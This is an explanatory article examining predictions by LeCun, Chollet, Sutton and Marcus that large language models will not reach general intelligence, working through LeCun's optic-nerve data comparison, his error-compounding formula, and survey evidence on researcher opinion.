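# Predictions That Large Language Models Will Not Reach General Intelligence

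## What is being predicted, and about which systems

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. After further training, it can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. OpenAI made the technology famous with ChatGPT in November 2022, and the largest technology companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into bigger models and the computers to run them. Several AI companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across cognitive tasks. Over the same years, some well-known researchers have predicted that LLMs will not reach AGI, however large they grow. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is probably the most persistent. François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus reach similar conclusions for different reasons.

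Whether these predictions were right depends partly on what "LLM" and "AGI" mean. Since 2022, "LLM" has come to mean a much larger system, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

### How an LLM is built

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. At each position in the text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that did come next more probable. The penalty at position t is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at that position, and training aims to minimise the sum of these penalties over all positions. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it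 one in a hundred. The method works on almost any text because nobody has to label it.

To write, the network predicts a probability distribution over the next token, the software picks a token from it and adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. GPT-3, an autoregressive model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* describes GPT-3 as creating a mystery about whether those layers held anything beyond "the simple completion of sentences".

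After pretraining, a network only continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. To make it helpful, companies pay people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, pushes the LLM towards answers that the second network scores highly. ChatGPT was trained this way. The feedback comes from thousands of people, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, called the cost of employing them a major bottleneck.

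After OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, a further stage of training became standard. In this stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. It makes many attempts at each problem, writing out long intermediate reasoning before each answer, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, and no longer on how closely the text resembles human writing.

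The remaining additions are outside the network. Retrieval software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Tools let the model call a calculator, a database or a formal planner. In March 2025, AAAI listed all of these as ways to make answers more factual. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. It lets the model run code, read the error message, try again, keep notes in files and continue for hours. The parameters usually stay fixed throughout, so anything that carries over from one session to the next is in the notes.

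In 2022 "LLM" meant a text predictor, usually with a chat window, but in 2026 it means a system with a text predictor at its core. Much of what that system can do comes from later training and the software around the predictor. The term was already being used loosely by February 2024, when the linguist Mark Liberman wrote in a comment on Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) that "LLM" had "taken over the space" and that LeCun was really talking about deep neural networks in general.

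This matters for old criticisms. LeCun argued in July 2025, in a conversation that Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes, that an LLM spends a constant amount of computation on each token, so a hard yes-or-no question gets no more thought than an easy one. That is accurate for a model that must answer at once. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its "yes", and the total computation grows with every one of them. (LeCun's reply would be that people do most of their thinking without writing it down, mathematics and perhaps coding aside.)

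### The "off-ramp"

The best-known statement of the prediction comes from LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, who posted on Twitter on 4 February: "On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp."

Sixteen months later, Chollet used the same image in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "I see LLMs as more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI." Chollet was then at Google and had created the ARC benchmark, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised answers would not help. Just before the off-ramp remark, he said OpenAI had "set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten.

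The two researchers have not always meant the same thing by calling large language models an "off-ramp". The term can mean that work on these models briefly delays progress toward general intelligence, or that it will never lead there.

### Four different claims

The mildest claim is that scaling up pretraining will not be enough by itself. In October 2023, LeCun wrote that the weak reasoning and planning of autoregressive LLMs "will not be fixed by making them bigger" (LeCun, 2023). In early 2025 he told the news agency AFP that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Few people now defend the opposite view, and even in 2024 many optimists did not. Patel described friends who expected AGI within a couple of years but agreed that scaling was not everything. They disagreed with Chollet about how hard the rest would be, which is easy to miss when the debate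 is described as one about "scaling". They thought the rest, some form of RL to make models reason step by step, would be fairly easy to add, while Chollet thought it was "the very hard and unobvious part".

A stronger claim is that LLMs are a necessary part of AGI but that something else is needed too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds roughly this view. The claim is hard to test because "something else" is vague. For example, if a researcher said in 2023 that one or two breakthroughs were missing, it is unclear whether RL on checkable problems was one of them or just good engineering.

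Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and LeCun have both said that LLMs are a dead end. In a conversation transcribed by Digital Watch, LeCun called them "a dead end if you are interested in reaching human-level AI", but said they were useful for much else and likely to keep a role in turning thoughts into language. By January 2026, after leaving Meta to found a start-up, he was blunter. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes his New York Times interview, in which he said LLMs are "not a path to superintelligence or even human-level intelligence".

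The last claim, which concerns people and money, is that work on LLMs delays AGI. Chollet, who estimated the delay at five to ten years, gave two reasons: OpenAI had ended the custom of publishing frontier research, and excitement about LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other ideas. LeCun complains of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley. The claim does not follow from LLMs being a dead end, since a dead end would cause little delay if enough people were exploring other approaches. It could also be true even if LLMs did reach AGI by a slow route. It is close to untestable because nobody can observe the 2020s without ChatGPT, and the same boom paid for chips and attracted researchers that now support work on rival approaches.

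| Researcher | Position on LLMs | Expected successor |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Dead end as the basis of human-level AI, useful for language; the rush into them crowds out better ideas | World models, which predict how a situation will change, built on the JEPA design |
| Richard Sutton | Dead end | Agents that learn from their own experience |
| François Chollet | Off-ramp that has delayed AGI; neural networks stay on as a component | Program synthesis: a search for short programs, guided by neural networks |
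| Gary Marcus | Scaling will not suffice; LLMs have real but limited uses | Neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules |
| Demis Hassabis | Necessary part, not enough | Foundation models plus a few further breakthroughs |

Chollet's prediction is the hardest to classify. In the Patel interview, Chollet described a future system built mostly around program search, with deep learning guiding where to look, so something like an LLM would be part of AGI. Chollet also said that scaling deep learning would keep bringing benefits but would not lead to AGI. Better products are therefore not evidence against Chollet's prediction about AGI, though they are evidence against people who expected the benefits to stop.

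### How many researchers agree

The figure that critics cite most often comes from the AAAI report of March 2025, in which 76% of survey respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording from the report. A panel of 24 researchers produced the report and surveyed the society's community. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research environment, and just over half were in North America.

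This survey result supports only the mildest of LeCun's claims, though Fortune presented it as majority backing for him. Respondents would have ticked "unlikely" whether they thought LLMs needed one more component or were useless. The question covered all current approaches, not just LLMs, and set no date. It is also unclear what "current" meant to respondents. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, while the first reasoning models were appearing, so some respondents may have had those models in mind and others pretraining alone.

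The 76% may not represent 361 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI.

Other answers do show a preference about what should come next. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of respondents said neural networks alone would not be enough for human-level intelligence. In the part on reasoning, 61.8% said symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of those needed for human-level reasoning, which is closer to Marcus's view than to LeCun's.

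O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, distrust polls that treat researchers as able to foretell the future, because a single forecast hides how uncertain and divided a field is. They are less critical of the AAAI poll, which asked people to reflect on their own discipline. That distinction is reasonable, but the AAAI poll still only records opinion at one moment, almost two years ago.

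### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many researchers use a looser standard, human-level performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which leaves open how wide the range is and whether the human is an average adult or an expert.

In the Patel interview, Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to take on any problem and "very quickly master it using very little data". A system with ten thousand skills does not meet this definition if it needed a huge number of examples to learn each one. LeCun prefers to speak of human-level AI, which he says requires understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. By that standard, a model that programs better than any human could still fall short because it does not understand what happens when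 a cup tips over.

In the interview, Patel asked Chollet to imagine that companies had recorded every remote worker's screen, trained models on the recordings and replaced all the workers, producing trillions of dollars of output. He asked whether that would still be memorisation. Chollet said it could be, because memorisation can automate almost anything that does not change, and "You're still not going to have intelligence." He doubted that the scenario would happen, because programmers meet new problems all the time. If it did, the prediction that LLMs will not reach AGI would very probably be wrong by OpenAI's definition but still correct by Chollet's. Chollet had published his definition in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so he did not adopt it in response to the success of later models.

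Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives their combined forecast as a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the same survey asked about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two forecasts can hardly both be right.

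### Which predictions can be scored

A prediction can be scored only if its author gave a date, or a period with an end date, and named something an outsider could check. A fair test uses the author's own definition of AGI from when the prediction was made. It should also count a system as an LLM if its core is a network pretrained to predict tokens, whatever later training and tools surround it, because otherwise critics could dismiss any success by saying the system was not an LLM. LeCun told the July 2025 audience that something would reach human-level intelligence, and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". That may turn out to be correct, but it would allow almost any success to be attributed to something other than LLMs.

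Several predictions are specific enough to test. In June 2024, Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year, which is mildly worded but includes a number and a deadline. He also said that there would be more software engineers in five years, not fewer, which can be checked in June 2029. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) reports that LeCun gave LLMs a "very short" shelf life, about five years. Usage figures can settle that prediction in May 2028.

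LeCun's July 2025 timeline can be only partly checked. The shortest time LeCun could imagine for being "on a good path" to human-level intelligence was five years, which sets a date of mid-2030, but people will disagree about what counts as a good path. The January 2026 warning that the industry will "eventually" hit a dead end has no date, and neither does the line that Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has repeated since 2012, that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

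Some optimistic predictions are also hard to disprove. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", according to Fortune. He named a year, but because he said "could", he would not be proved wrong if 2026 passed without AGI.

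## A child's sensory data compared with a text corpus

As part of his case against LLMs, LeCun calculates that by the age of four, a child has taken in more data through the eyes than an LLM gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. He concludes that people learn most of what they know by watching the world and acting in it, and that text holds too little information to replace that experience. LeCun shows his calculation, so anyone can check it, and the numbers have changed a good deal since 2024.

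### The optic-nerve calculation

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) began by estimating the amount of text used to train an LLM. LLMs of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At 2 bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 20 terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read it all.

For the child, LeCun took 16,000 waking hours in the first four years, about 11 hours a day, which comes to 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, and he assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second in all:

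2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.76 × 10⁷ s ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child's sensory data is 58 times the size of the text, a ratio rounded down to 50 on the slide. At that rate, a child takes in as much data as the LLM's training text contains in about 280 waking hours.

In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a seminar talk at New York University eighteen months later, LeCun (2025) changed three of these inputs. He increased the corpus to 3 × 10¹³ tokens, set each token at 3 bytes, and cut the rate for each nerve fibre from 10 bytes a second to 1. The text then comes to 9 × 10¹³ bytes and the child's visual data to 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. This reduces the child's lead from 58-fold to about 1.3-fold, but the slide still ends with the claim that a four-year-old "has seen more data than an LLM".

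The lower nerve rate is much closer to what physiologists have found. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Koch and colleagues (2006), who recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second along a million fibres. Each fibre therefore carries about 10 bits a second, or a little over 1 byte. LeCun's original figure was 10 bytes, so he may have mixed up bits and bytes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, which checks his claims one at a time, also estimates about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes.

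The 2025 slide also misstates the time needed to read the larger corpus. It gives 450,000 years at 12 hours a day, but reading at that pace would take about 300,000 years. The slide's figure fits an eight-hour day.

The size of a token is harder to settle. LeCun's change to 3 bytes is defensible because two bytes can label only 65,536 different tokens, and many recent models have larger vocabularies. Corpora have also grown. The LessWrong essay lists training sets for leading open models that range from 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3) to 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout). The table shows how many times more data a four-year-old has received than each corpus contains.

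| Text corpus | Size in bytes | Child's lead at 20 MB/s | Child's lead at 2 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each (LeCun, 2024) | 2 × 10¹³ | 58 | 5.8 |
| 30 trillion tokens, 3 bytes each (LeCun, 2025) | 9 × 10¹³ | 13 | 1.3 |
| 40 trillion tokens, 2 bytes each | 8 × 10¹³ | 14 | 1.4 |
| 40 trillion tokens, 3 bytes each | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 9.6 | 0.96 |

The child's lead disappears when the comparison uses the better estimate of the nerve's data rate and the largest text corpus. LeCun seems to have accepted something close to this. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he put both totals at about 10¹⁴ bytes in a talk in Paris in July 2026. Equal totals are a weaker premise than a 50-fold lead, but they still suggest that visual data is plentiful. A child takes in about as much data through sight in four years as nearly all public text contains, and by LeCun's figures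 people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour.

### Words heard and words read

A text corpus, however, contains far more words than a child encounters. The LessWrong essay estimates that a 12-year-old has encountered something like 100 million words, which is probably too high. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds about 30 trillion words, or 300,000 times as many. A four-year-old has heard perhaps 10 to 20 million words, so the ratio at that age is over a million to one.

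The optic-nerve calculation suggests that LLMs need richer data, while the word count suggests that they need a better way of learning, since a child learns to speak fluently from a tiny fraction of the text. These explanations partly conflict, because the more of a child's success we attribute to sensory data, the less reason we have to think the child's learning algorithm is special.

In the same slides, LeCun says that a child takes in more data than a language model and that machine learning "sucks" compared with humans and animals, giving the example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours. He can reconcile these claims by saying that the teenager's earlier years of looking and moving supplied most of what driving requires. The LessWrong essay makes the same argument, describing the driving lessons as fine-tuning after "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". It gives a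 similar explanation for why a child needs fewer words than a model. A child who hears "zebra" already has a category for horse-shaped animals and only has to attach the word to it, while a model that sees only text must work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

If this is right, adding sensory data should let a model learn language from far fewer words. Researchers have begun to test this, with results described below.

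### What the bytes leave out

A recording can take up many bytes even if a learner gets little from it. In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman raised this objection with LeCun, suggesting that language is "already very compressed" and might hold enough knowledge to build a model of the physical world (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun answered that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, although a simulated one would do, and that language only approximately describes what people perceive and imagine. He acknowledged that philosophers and AI researchers are divided about this.

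*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates the information in each source directly. It assumes that English carries about 1 bit per character, so a four-character token holds 4 bits of information even though it takes 16 to store. It also counts the two eyes as 1.2 eyes because they see nearly the same scene. On these assumptions, a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much visual information as 40 trillion tokens contain, and a four-year-old about four times as much. This supports LeCun's argument more than the raw byte count does. But the estimate removes nearly all the repetition from the text, while removing from the visual signal only what the retina removes. Each second of vision is mostly like the next, and I know of no good figure for how much information would remain if that repetition were removed too.

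LeCun accepts that video is redundant, as Dina reports, but regards this as an advantage. Both LLMs and his own designs learn by self-supervision, in which the training software hides part of the data and the model learns to predict it from the rest. This works only if the parts share information. A model can learn from many overlapping views of a cup that the cup is a single solid object, but it would learn nothing from the same number of bytes of random noise. LeCun is right about this, but his reply undermines the byte count as a measure, because a thousand hours in the same kitchen do not contain a thousand times as much structure as one hour. The structure is also hard to extract. After at least ten years of work on video prediction, LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that self-supervised learning from video has turned out "much harder than from text".

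The total also depends on where in the visual system it is measured. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put sensory input at about 10⁹ bits a second, a hundred times the rate in the optic nerve. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that they measured at the cones, the eye's colour receptors. One eye has 6 million cones, and at about 270 bits a second each, they produce 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second, or more than 10¹⁶ bytes over four years. The retina discards about 99% of this data before the signal reaches the optic nerve.

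Zheng and Meister's better-known figure is for behaviour. They estimate that it runs at about 10 bits a second, an average over activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. Over 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds, this comes to 5.76 × 10⁸ bits, or 72 megabytes. LeCun's 2025 corpus is more than a million times larger. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit rate is the rate at which people choose among possible actions and carry out the choice. The 72 megabytes are therefore not a measure of all the data a child learns from. A typist who picks keys at 10 bits a second is still receiving millions of bits through the eyes, and some of them may change the brain without affecting the next keystroke.

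The figure is disputed even as a measure of behaviour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system.

The brain's storage capacity sets a rough upper limit on how much sensory data a child could keep. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each can store around 5 bits, for a total of about 60 terabytes. That is about half of what the optic nerves deliver in four years by LeCun's later estimate, so the child must discard at least about half of the data.

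### Blindness and evolution

People born blind are probably the best evidence against the argument. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, recalls in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet he points out that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else.

A table in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives 10⁷ bits a second for vision, 10⁶ for touch and 10⁵ for hearing. At those rates, a blind four-year-old has received about 8 terabytes, less than a tenth of LeCun's 2025 corpus. If understanding depended on the number of bytes received, an LLM trained on that corpus should understand the world better than the child does. LeCun could answer that the child receives more data through touch, since he told Fridman that touch has "a similar bandwidth"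 to vision, but the table puts it ten times lower.

Blind children do not seem to need visual data to learn language. *Language and Experience* (Landau and Gleitman, 1985) describes blind children who learned to use even words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. When told to look up, one of them raised her hands and kept her head still.

These cases are consistent with another version of LeCun's argument, that what matters may be interaction with a physical world through whatever sense is available. A blind child still reaches for things, drops them and bumps into furniture, and an LLM in pretraining does none of that. This view is reasonable, but the optic-nerve calculation does not support it.

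Evolution complicates both comparisons, because a newborn's brain already has inherited structure. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each is 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is too small to hold a large store of facts about the world, but it can specify how the brain is wired, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. Even a small specification may greatly reduce the amount of data a child needs to learn. If so, giving a machine a child's experience might not be enough to produce a child's understanding.

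LeCun answers this indirectly in his slides with a chart of infant development, which shows that babies begin to expect objects to fall only after several months. He takes that as a sign that they learn about gravity by watching. He may well be right, though some abilities also appear late because the brain is still maturing.

Whatever their origin, these expectations save people a lot of practice. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. When the researchers hid the main visual cues at the same time, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2.

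### Models trained on a child's experience

Several groups have trained neural networks on roughly the sensory data a child gets. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking time, and paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned frames into vectors and another turned utterances into vectors. Training made the vectors of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two occurred at the same moment.

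The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures and had it choose the picture that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 concepts, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67%. On a harder test with 64 kinds of object, photographed against plain backgrounds, the model trained on the child's data scored 35%.

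A fairly ordinary network can learn what some nouns refer to from a small sample of one child's life, with no built-in knowledge of language. This supports LeCun's view that such data is rich. It also suggests that existing learning methods can use the data, which is some evidence against the view that a wholly new learner is necessary. But matching 22 nouns to pictures is much less than a two-year-old can do, and the network was given speech that people had already transcribed.

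Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained vision models, without language, on 200 hours of head-camera video from a single child. Their best models reached on average 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of curated photographs. The video is not directly comparable to LeCun's 16,000 hours because it covers little more than 1% of that time, and nobody has yet recorded anything close to a child's full visual experience.

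Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. In the first round, the winning entries scored higher on the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. A model can therefore learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. However, these models do not hold a conversation or know much about the world, and most go through the same text many times, which no child does.

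In the 2024 round, one track let entrants replace half the text with images and captions, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence against the idea that sensory data makes up for missing words, because captioned still pictures are a poor substitute for a child's moving, touchable surroundings. The organisers also found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher. In 2025 they limited computation and added a track in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback. New architectures and training objectives tended to do best that year, and the link between computation and scores was weaker.

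Work on full-sized training methods has brought smaller gains. In one recent example described in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in its own corpus, then added these to the training data. For models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as 20 times more unique text would have.

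Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, with no words or pictures of the world. About 160 million tokens of this data made later language training 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text did when used in the same way. This result is hard to reconcile with any argument based on the amount of data.

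The essay also suggests that the brain needs less data partly because it is bigger, with about 150 trillion synapses against a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The usual scaling law lets us check how much this could explain. It models a network's prediction error as

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants fitted to experiments. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), a model with 150 trillion parameters would need about 16 trillion tokens to match one with 10 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. That saves a factor of 2.5, when the gap to explain is 300,000. The law comes from much smaller models and a synapse is not a parameter, so the result is only a rough guide, but size alone looks like a poor explanation.

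### Efficiency and reachable capability

The word count is good evidence that people learn language from far less text than LLMs do, but it does not follow that LLMs will stop short of human ability. A learner that needs 300,000 times as many words can still become very capable if it has them, and once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it can pay for. The LessWrong essay argues that even a permanent 100-fold disadvantage in data would not prevent rapid automation of jobs. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so for him the disadvantage would matter however capable the model became.

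LeCun's claim about capability is stronger. He told Fridman that "there's just not enough information" in language to build a good model of the world. The optic-nerve calculation cannot establish this, because the two totals are now about equal and a large sensory total does not show that text lacks anything in particular. He would need to identify knowledge that people get from the senses and that no amount of text contains. The feel of a slipping glass may be an example. Even then, his conclusion would apply only to text-only models, and Byrnes notes that a fair count would have to include the images that current models train on. LeCun called such additions "hacks" in 2024 and expects world models trained on video to do better.

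Slow learning is most harmful where data is scarce or expensive, as it is for robots. In his 2025 slides, LeCun accepts that AI systems can pass the bar exam and prove theorems, then asks where his domestic robot and fully self-driving car are. The car is now a weaker example because Waymo's vehicles have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver. However, they needed far more practice than any teenager needs to learn to drive.

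Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then 30 hours of driving lessons. He thinks no existing algorithm would pass. EfficientZero V2 is a system that learns games by planning inside its own model of them. The essay's author thinks there is about a 60% chance that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment, and the author expects the necessary model to be too large for a car's computer.

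## LeCun's claim that errors accumulate and that language models cannot plan

LeCun's separate argument about how LLMs write would apply even to a model with ideal training data. An LLM produces an answer one token at a time and cannot take a token back. He expects small mistakes to build up until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. He also says LLMs cannot reason or plan.

### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

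Let e be the probability that a token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate e of 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, estimates that the chance of being right halves every 0.69/e tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. LeCun accepted on Twitter in 2023 that training can reduce e, but said that one "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". In slides for a New York University seminar, which the marketing news site PPC Land describes, he concluded that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

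The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that independence is "a very strong assumption", as *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records. One error can make later errors more likely. If a chatbot playing chess wrongly writes that it has captured a queen, it will continue as if the queen were gone, and its next moves will probably be worse. Early LLMs were prone to this because they had learned from finished text, which seldom shows a writer noticing a mistake and fixing it. But errors can also cluster in the problems a model does not understand, so its answers to other problems can be long and still correct.

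LeCun's formula allows for many correct answers, which he describes as a tree whose branches could be different wordings or different proofs. But he counts an answer as wrong from then on once it leaves the tree. A proof with a false start on page one would count as wrong even if the writer crossed it out on page two. The assumption that a model never recovers affects the result most.

### Adding recovery

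Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. At each token, a system that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t tokens, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ)

As the text gets longer, the probability settles at r/(e + r), which is about 91% for e = 0.01 and r = 0.1. LeCun's formula, which is this model with r = 0, gives 0.004% after 1,000 tokens for the same e.

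Real systems are somewhere in between because some errors are permanent. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot get it back. If one error in a hundred is permanent, the exponential decline returns, but the chance of success halves about every 7,600 tokens instead of every 70.

An outside checker helps even if the model never notices its own mistakes. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens has ten steps of 100 tokens each, and a proof checker such as Lean tests each step before the model continues. With e = 0.01, a step needs 2.7 tries on average, so the proof takes about 2,700 tokens. If the checker tested only finished proofs, the model would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens. Miranda argues that if recovery fits the data better, researchers should compare autoregressive models with and without a checker, instead of abandoning them for another design. Miranda proposes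 an experiment to settle this but reports no results.

Reasoning models do some of this checking themselves. RL rewards a correct final answer, so an attempt that recovers from a mistake gets the same reward as one without mistakes, and training makes such recoveries more likely. The model also trains on its own mistakes, which it cannot do by imitating finished text. In its intermediate reasoning, it may substitute a solution back into the original equation, try a second method, or write "wait" and return to an earlier step. The wrong tokens remain in the context, but the model can disregard them when generating later ones. Coding agents can also use error messages as an external check.

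Critics doubt that reasoning traces are really reasoning. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who has argued for several years that people make too much of them. The written steps may not show how the model reached its answer, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to audit the model. But LeCun's formula is about whether the final answer is right, and extra reasoning can make a right answer more likely even if the text is a poor record of what happened inside the network.

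### Computation per token

LeCun also claims that language models cannot do hard thinking because they use a constant amount of computation per token. This claim depends on the network's depth. Each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the network can carry out one after another. Working out what a short program will print can require 10,000 operations, each using the result of the one before. GPT-3 had only 96 layers, so it had no general way to do that before producing its next token.

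Writing down intermediate results removes this limit. If the model records the program's state after each step, it can start the next step from that record. Over 10,000 tokens, it can run 960,000 layers of computation in sequence.

This answers LeCun only in part. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and in a standard LLM the top layer's results can reach the bottom layer only through the token the model writes. That is a narrow channel for something like a mental picture of moving parts. LeCun also says in the Digital Watch transcript that hard thinking means "searching for an answer, not just computing it", by imagining scenarios. He makes exceptions for mathematics and perhaps coding, where thinking can be done in writing, and these are also where reasoning models have improved most. Still, a model that tries three methods and abandons two is searching,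 even if it does so in text.

### The table, and the claims about reasoning and planning

LeCun gave his most testable example on Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this and that a model trained only on text would therefore never learn it, however powerful it became.

LeCun was wrong within about a year, since chatbots trained on text could answer the question by early 2023. One question is a weak test, especially since the interview included the explanation. But the general claim looks wrong too, because people write about drinks sliding off trays and luggage riding on carts, and a model can combine such descriptions to answer a question that nobody has written out.

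By March 2024 LeCun had softened the claim. He told Fridman that there are "probably more complex scenarios" that an LLM may never have encountered and may not be able to identify as possible or impossible. This version is more plausible but much harder to test, because he gave no specific example to try on later models.

In the same conversation he allowed that LLMs might reason and plan in "a very primitive way", then said that they "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". That described the models of early 2024 reasonably well, but as a forecast about LLMs it has proved wrong about reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Mathematics is a severe test of the argument that errors accumulate,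 because a single wrong step can ruin a proof.

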